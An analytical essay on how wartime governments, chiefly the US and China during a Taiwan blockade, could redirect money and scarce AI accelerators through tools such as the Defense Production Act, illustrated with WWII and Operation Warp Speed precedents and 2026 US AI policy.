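A government at war could replace much of the money that investors withdrew from AI, even while its economy shrank, but the missing chips would be much harder to replace. During a blockade, it would influence AI mainly by deciding who used the installed accelerators and the few new ones, which could speed up frontier AI or slow it down.

A shrinking economy can spend more on one technology because any one technology takes only a small part of national income. Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on AI and a war reduces GDP by 6.6%, Bloomberg's February estimate for the United States. Raising AI's share to 2.14% would keep AI spending constant, and raising it to 4% would increase spending by 87%.

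### Past emergencies

The Soviet Union did this on a far larger scale in the Second World War. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that its GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, while Germany occupied much of its farmland and industry. Military spending more than doubled over the same period, causing terrible hardship for civilians.

The American economy grew during World War II, but the government still had to choose what to give up. Car companies built more than three million cars in 1941. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and the companies switched to making tanks, trucks and aircraft engines.

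Federal research grew at the same time. The Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and other urgent projects. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* counts over 2,200 contracts, worth about $7.4 billion in today's money. That total is only about one and a half times what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

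*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on every invention the OSRD funded to compare clusters, each made up of one place and one field of technology, that received different amounts of the funding. The more heavily funded clusters produced more inventions after the war, and the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. They also gained more high-tech companies and jobs, apparently because inventors and businesses gathered there and built on each other's work.

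The OSRD chose contractors it thought could deliver quickly, so some of these places might have boomed anyway. Comparing each cluster with its own past accounts for any lead it already had, but not for growth that was about to start. Some clusters may also have grown by attracting inventors from elsewhere, in which case the country as a whole gained less.

The wartime projects could also find substitutes for some scarce materials. When the Manhattan Project could not get enough copper for its magnets, the Treasury lent it more than 13,000 tonnes of silver. No government has a comparable stock of substitutes for accelerators.

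Emergency priorities in the Second World War held back civilian technologies such as television. Commercial broadcasting began in the United States in July 1941, but the government stopped production of television sets the next year, and researchers at companies such as RCA moved to military work. This delayed television by several years. The war may also have made its later growth faster, because television spread quickly after the war with the help of electronics that engineers had developed for radar.

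Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is a more recent example of a government spending heavily in a recession. It began in May 2020, and US GDP fell by about 2% that year. The government committed more than $10 billion to several vaccines and paid companies to start production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators authorised the first vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. The two companies had an advance order from the programme but had not taken its research money. Years of earlier research also made this speed possible.

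Manufacturing took longer. The programme aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies released only a little over 60 million by the end of that month. The vaccine orders also displaced other medicines. Horizon Therapeutics ran short of Tepezza, a drug for an eye disease, because the manufacturer gave the drug's production slots to vaccines. The government had used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine orders priority, and it could do the same for military orders of AI chips.

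### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. The US government's audit office lists three parts of the act, called titles, that are still in effect (GAO 2025). Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III covers financial support for industry, and Title VII contains various other powers.

The main tool in Title I is the rated order, a purchase order that a company must put ahead of its ordinary business. Under the Commerce Department's rules, it works like this:

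1. A government agency or its contractor places an order for an approved defence programme and marks it with a rating and a delivery date. There are two ratings, DO and DX. DX is the higher one, which the Pentagon keeps for its most urgent programmes.
2. A company that normally sells the product must generally accept the order on its usual terms. It must reject an order that it cannot deliver on time and offer the earliest date it can meet.
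3. The company delays ordinary orders if it needs their production slots. A DX order also goes ahead of a DO order.
4. The company places rated orders with its own suppliers for the parts it needs, so the priority passes down the supply chain.
5. The act protects the company from damages if obeying a rated order makes it break another contract. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

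Suppose American plants could finish 1,000 accelerators a week and had promised all of them to cloud companies. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for 300 a week, the cloud companies would get 700. If it ordered 2,000, it could get at most 1,000. The rules bind only companies in the United States, so they would cover TSMC's plants in Arizona but not those in Taiwan.

Allocation powers go further, letting the government tell a company to reserve capacity for defence or limit how much of a material anyone may use for a given purpose. Before controlling a product's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Governments have rarely used these powers since the early Cold War, though the United States used them in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country.

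Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government make loans, guarantee private loans, buy products in advance and pay for equipment. The money comes from a special Treasury account that Congress has to fill, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*. On 22 October 2026, President Trump used Title III to support oil production and refining. A 2025 law provided $1 billion for energy projects under the act, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, while TSMC plans to invest more than $60 billion in 2026.

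The oil decision also shows how slowly money turns into capacity. Trump's memo blamed the shortage partly on long lead times and infrastructure bottlenecks, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that experts doubted the funding would increase refining and lower prices. A packaging plant has similar problems. Federal money could speed up construction in Arizona, but even subsidised chip plants take years to build and equip, so the act could not give the United States a complete packaging line in the first months of a blockade.

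Title VII of the Defense Production Act could let AI companies work together. Competitors can break antitrust law by sharing capacity or planning production jointly, but section 708 protects them if they act under a government-approved agreement. The attorney general must first decide that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive option would do. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that the second Trump administration has authorised this protection for munitions and nuclear energy.

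The act no longer lets the government requisition property or set prices. Congress let both powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. But an older provision, now part of the law on military conscription, lets the president take over a plant that refuses military orders.

Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump invoked it three weeks later, so Congress had presumably extended it. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would renew the act for five years but add conditions on using Title I. A lapse might not matter much in a war. When the United States fought Iraq in early 1991, the act had lapsed, and the government used other laws to give military orders priority.

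### Who would get the accelerators?

Weapons programmes would probably need few of the newest accelerators, because most weapons use older or specialised chips. Intelligence agencies could use many more, to search satellite images and intercepted messages or to find flaws in enemy software.

Peacetime military contracts are small compared with the AI industry. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four American AI companies signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each. That amount would buy 3,200 accelerators at an installed price of about $62,500 each, less than 0.1% of the roughly 4 million that American companies supplied in 2025. But if a blockade left only 5% of that supply, or 200,000 a year, a military order for 100,000 would take half.

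Operators of power grids, hospitals and banks would also have a claim on AI chips, because China could attack their computers during a war. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), already directs agencies to help such organisations get AI tools for cyber defence. Developers would meet most of this demand by running existing models, which would leave them fewer accelerators for research.

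Frontier developers could argue that the armed forces depend on their models. A developer with a rated contract could pass its rating on to chip suppliers, but only for what that contract required. It could not use an order for translation software to get chips for training its next model. The government would first have to decide that the training itself served national defence. Presidents have a lot of freedom to decide what serves national defence, as the decision on oil shows.

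The act ranks orders by their rating rather than by type of customer, so we can only guess which customers would come first. The Pentagon would have a practical advantage because it can place rated orders itself.

### How governments could speed up AI

Public money would help most after a blockade. In the earlier example, investors provided only half the planned money for two years. By making up the difference, the government could cut the final delay from 8.3 months to 2.4. Covering half of the almost $1 trillion that companies are spending in 2026 would cost roughly 1.5% of US GDP. Congress approved several times that much in relief during the pandemic.

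Faster permits and new power supplies would also matter mainly during the recovery, because in the first year data centres would be short of chips rather than electricity. Developers could use that year to finish buildings and grid connections, then install accelerators as soon as deliveries restarted.

Pooling compute could help immediately. At the end of 2025, a joint project using all the compute of the five leading developers would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. If compute normally triples every year, that equals almost 14 months of growth, more than the ten months that would be lost if deliveries fell by 90% for a year.

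Such a project would be very difficult because the accelerators are in many data centres, use different software and also serve paying customers. Companies would have to share their most valuable secrets, and fewer independent teams would be testing different ideas. Pooling would also increase compute only once. If the companies contributed half of what they had, the joint project would have 1.75 times OpenAI's compute, a gain of about six months. Such a wartime merger is conjecture, although section 708 offers a possible legal basis for a voluntary version.

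### How governments could slow it down

A government could also take compute away from developers. If it used a fifth of a developer's accelerators for military work, the developer would fall about 2.4 months behind, again assuming threefold growth. If it used half, the developer would fall 7.6 months behind. The chips would still run and earn revenue, so GDP might not change.

Losing staff could do more damage. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had come from China than from the United States. If the United States went to war with China, it might exclude many of them from sensitive work. It could make exceptions, as it did for the physicist Enrico Fermi, who worked on the first nuclear reactor while it still classed Italians as enemy aliens.

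Secrecy would make it harder for researchers to learn from each other. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War. The policy kept sensitive inventions out of public view but also reduced later inventions that built on them. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so new secrecy rules might hinder them less than the wartime policy hindered inventors. The rules would hinder them more if they also stopped teams within a company from talking to each other.

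*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a more extreme possibility, in which leaders come to see advanced AI as decisive during the war itself. The essay suggests this could lead to secret government projects, attacks on data centres and chip plants, and little room for safety research. If the two countries damaged each other's AI projects enough, AI could arrive much later. The essay describes its discussion of wartime effects as mostly speculation.

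### US policy in late 2026

The US government has spent more effort on supervising frontier models than on deciding who would get chips in an emergency. Its measures differ greatly in legal force:

| Measure or proposal | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Law | Companies must put rated orders first |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | Government tests and early access to models |
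| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary promise | Company controls, audits and board oversight |
| New export controls on uncooperative developers | Stated intent of a senior official | Limits on foreign access to models |
| Rated orders to put pressure on Nvidia | Reported, but denied by the Pentagon | More production for military projects |
| Joint wartime AI project | Conjecture | Pooled compute and staff |

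Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to design a system through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order rules out using this system to create a mandatory licence, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" licensing and notes that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October.

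Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal oversight teams, hire outside auditors and put an independent board committee in charge of the controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and does not create a government auditor or a common testing method. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have since promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

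Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force has told AI companies to report incidents. Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down, so his stated aims favour acceleration.

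But the administration has also acted against individual developers. In February 2026, after a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report that the Commerce Department then imposed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June and lifted them 18 days later. One court permanently blocked one of the risk designations, and an appeals court upheld another that lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

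Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of the Super Intelligence Force, has promised to use export controls and other powers against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that no clear rules limit how the government may use such powers. In a war, that uncertainty could make investors more cautious about a developer in a dispute with the government.

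The US government has used the Defense Production Act (DPA) on AI companies before, but only to obtain information. A Biden administration rule made developers report safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025.

In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the act to make Nvidia's board reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. An unnamed official said the law could force Nvidia to move production to military projects. The Pentagon told Newsweek that the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the law did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts (Free Press Journal,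 *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*). His objection would be weaker during a blockade, when the armed forces might really need the chips.

### China's support for domestic chips

The Chinese government has directed money and customers to domestic chipmakers for years. In May 2024, it set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). That is about 0.25% of China's annual GDP, and the fund can spend it over many years. China could afford to keep funding chipmakers even if a war reduced its GDP by the 11% that Bloomberg estimated in February.

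Chinese officials have also put pressure on buyers. Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. The Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that did so. These reports describe official guidance and subsidies rather than published national laws.

The Chinese Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, but they do not specify how many AI chips China should produce. In a war, China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since 2010, would let the state requisition civilian property and direct companies to produce what the armed forces need.

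China might use those powers to move chip production from phones to AI. Huawei relies on SMIC's most advanced lines for both, so an order to make fewer phone processors could increase the supply of AI chips while reducing GDP. How much this would help is uncertain, because SMIC's high failure rate would limit production and Chinese companies have depended heavily on foreign high-bandwidth memory, which a government order could not replace.
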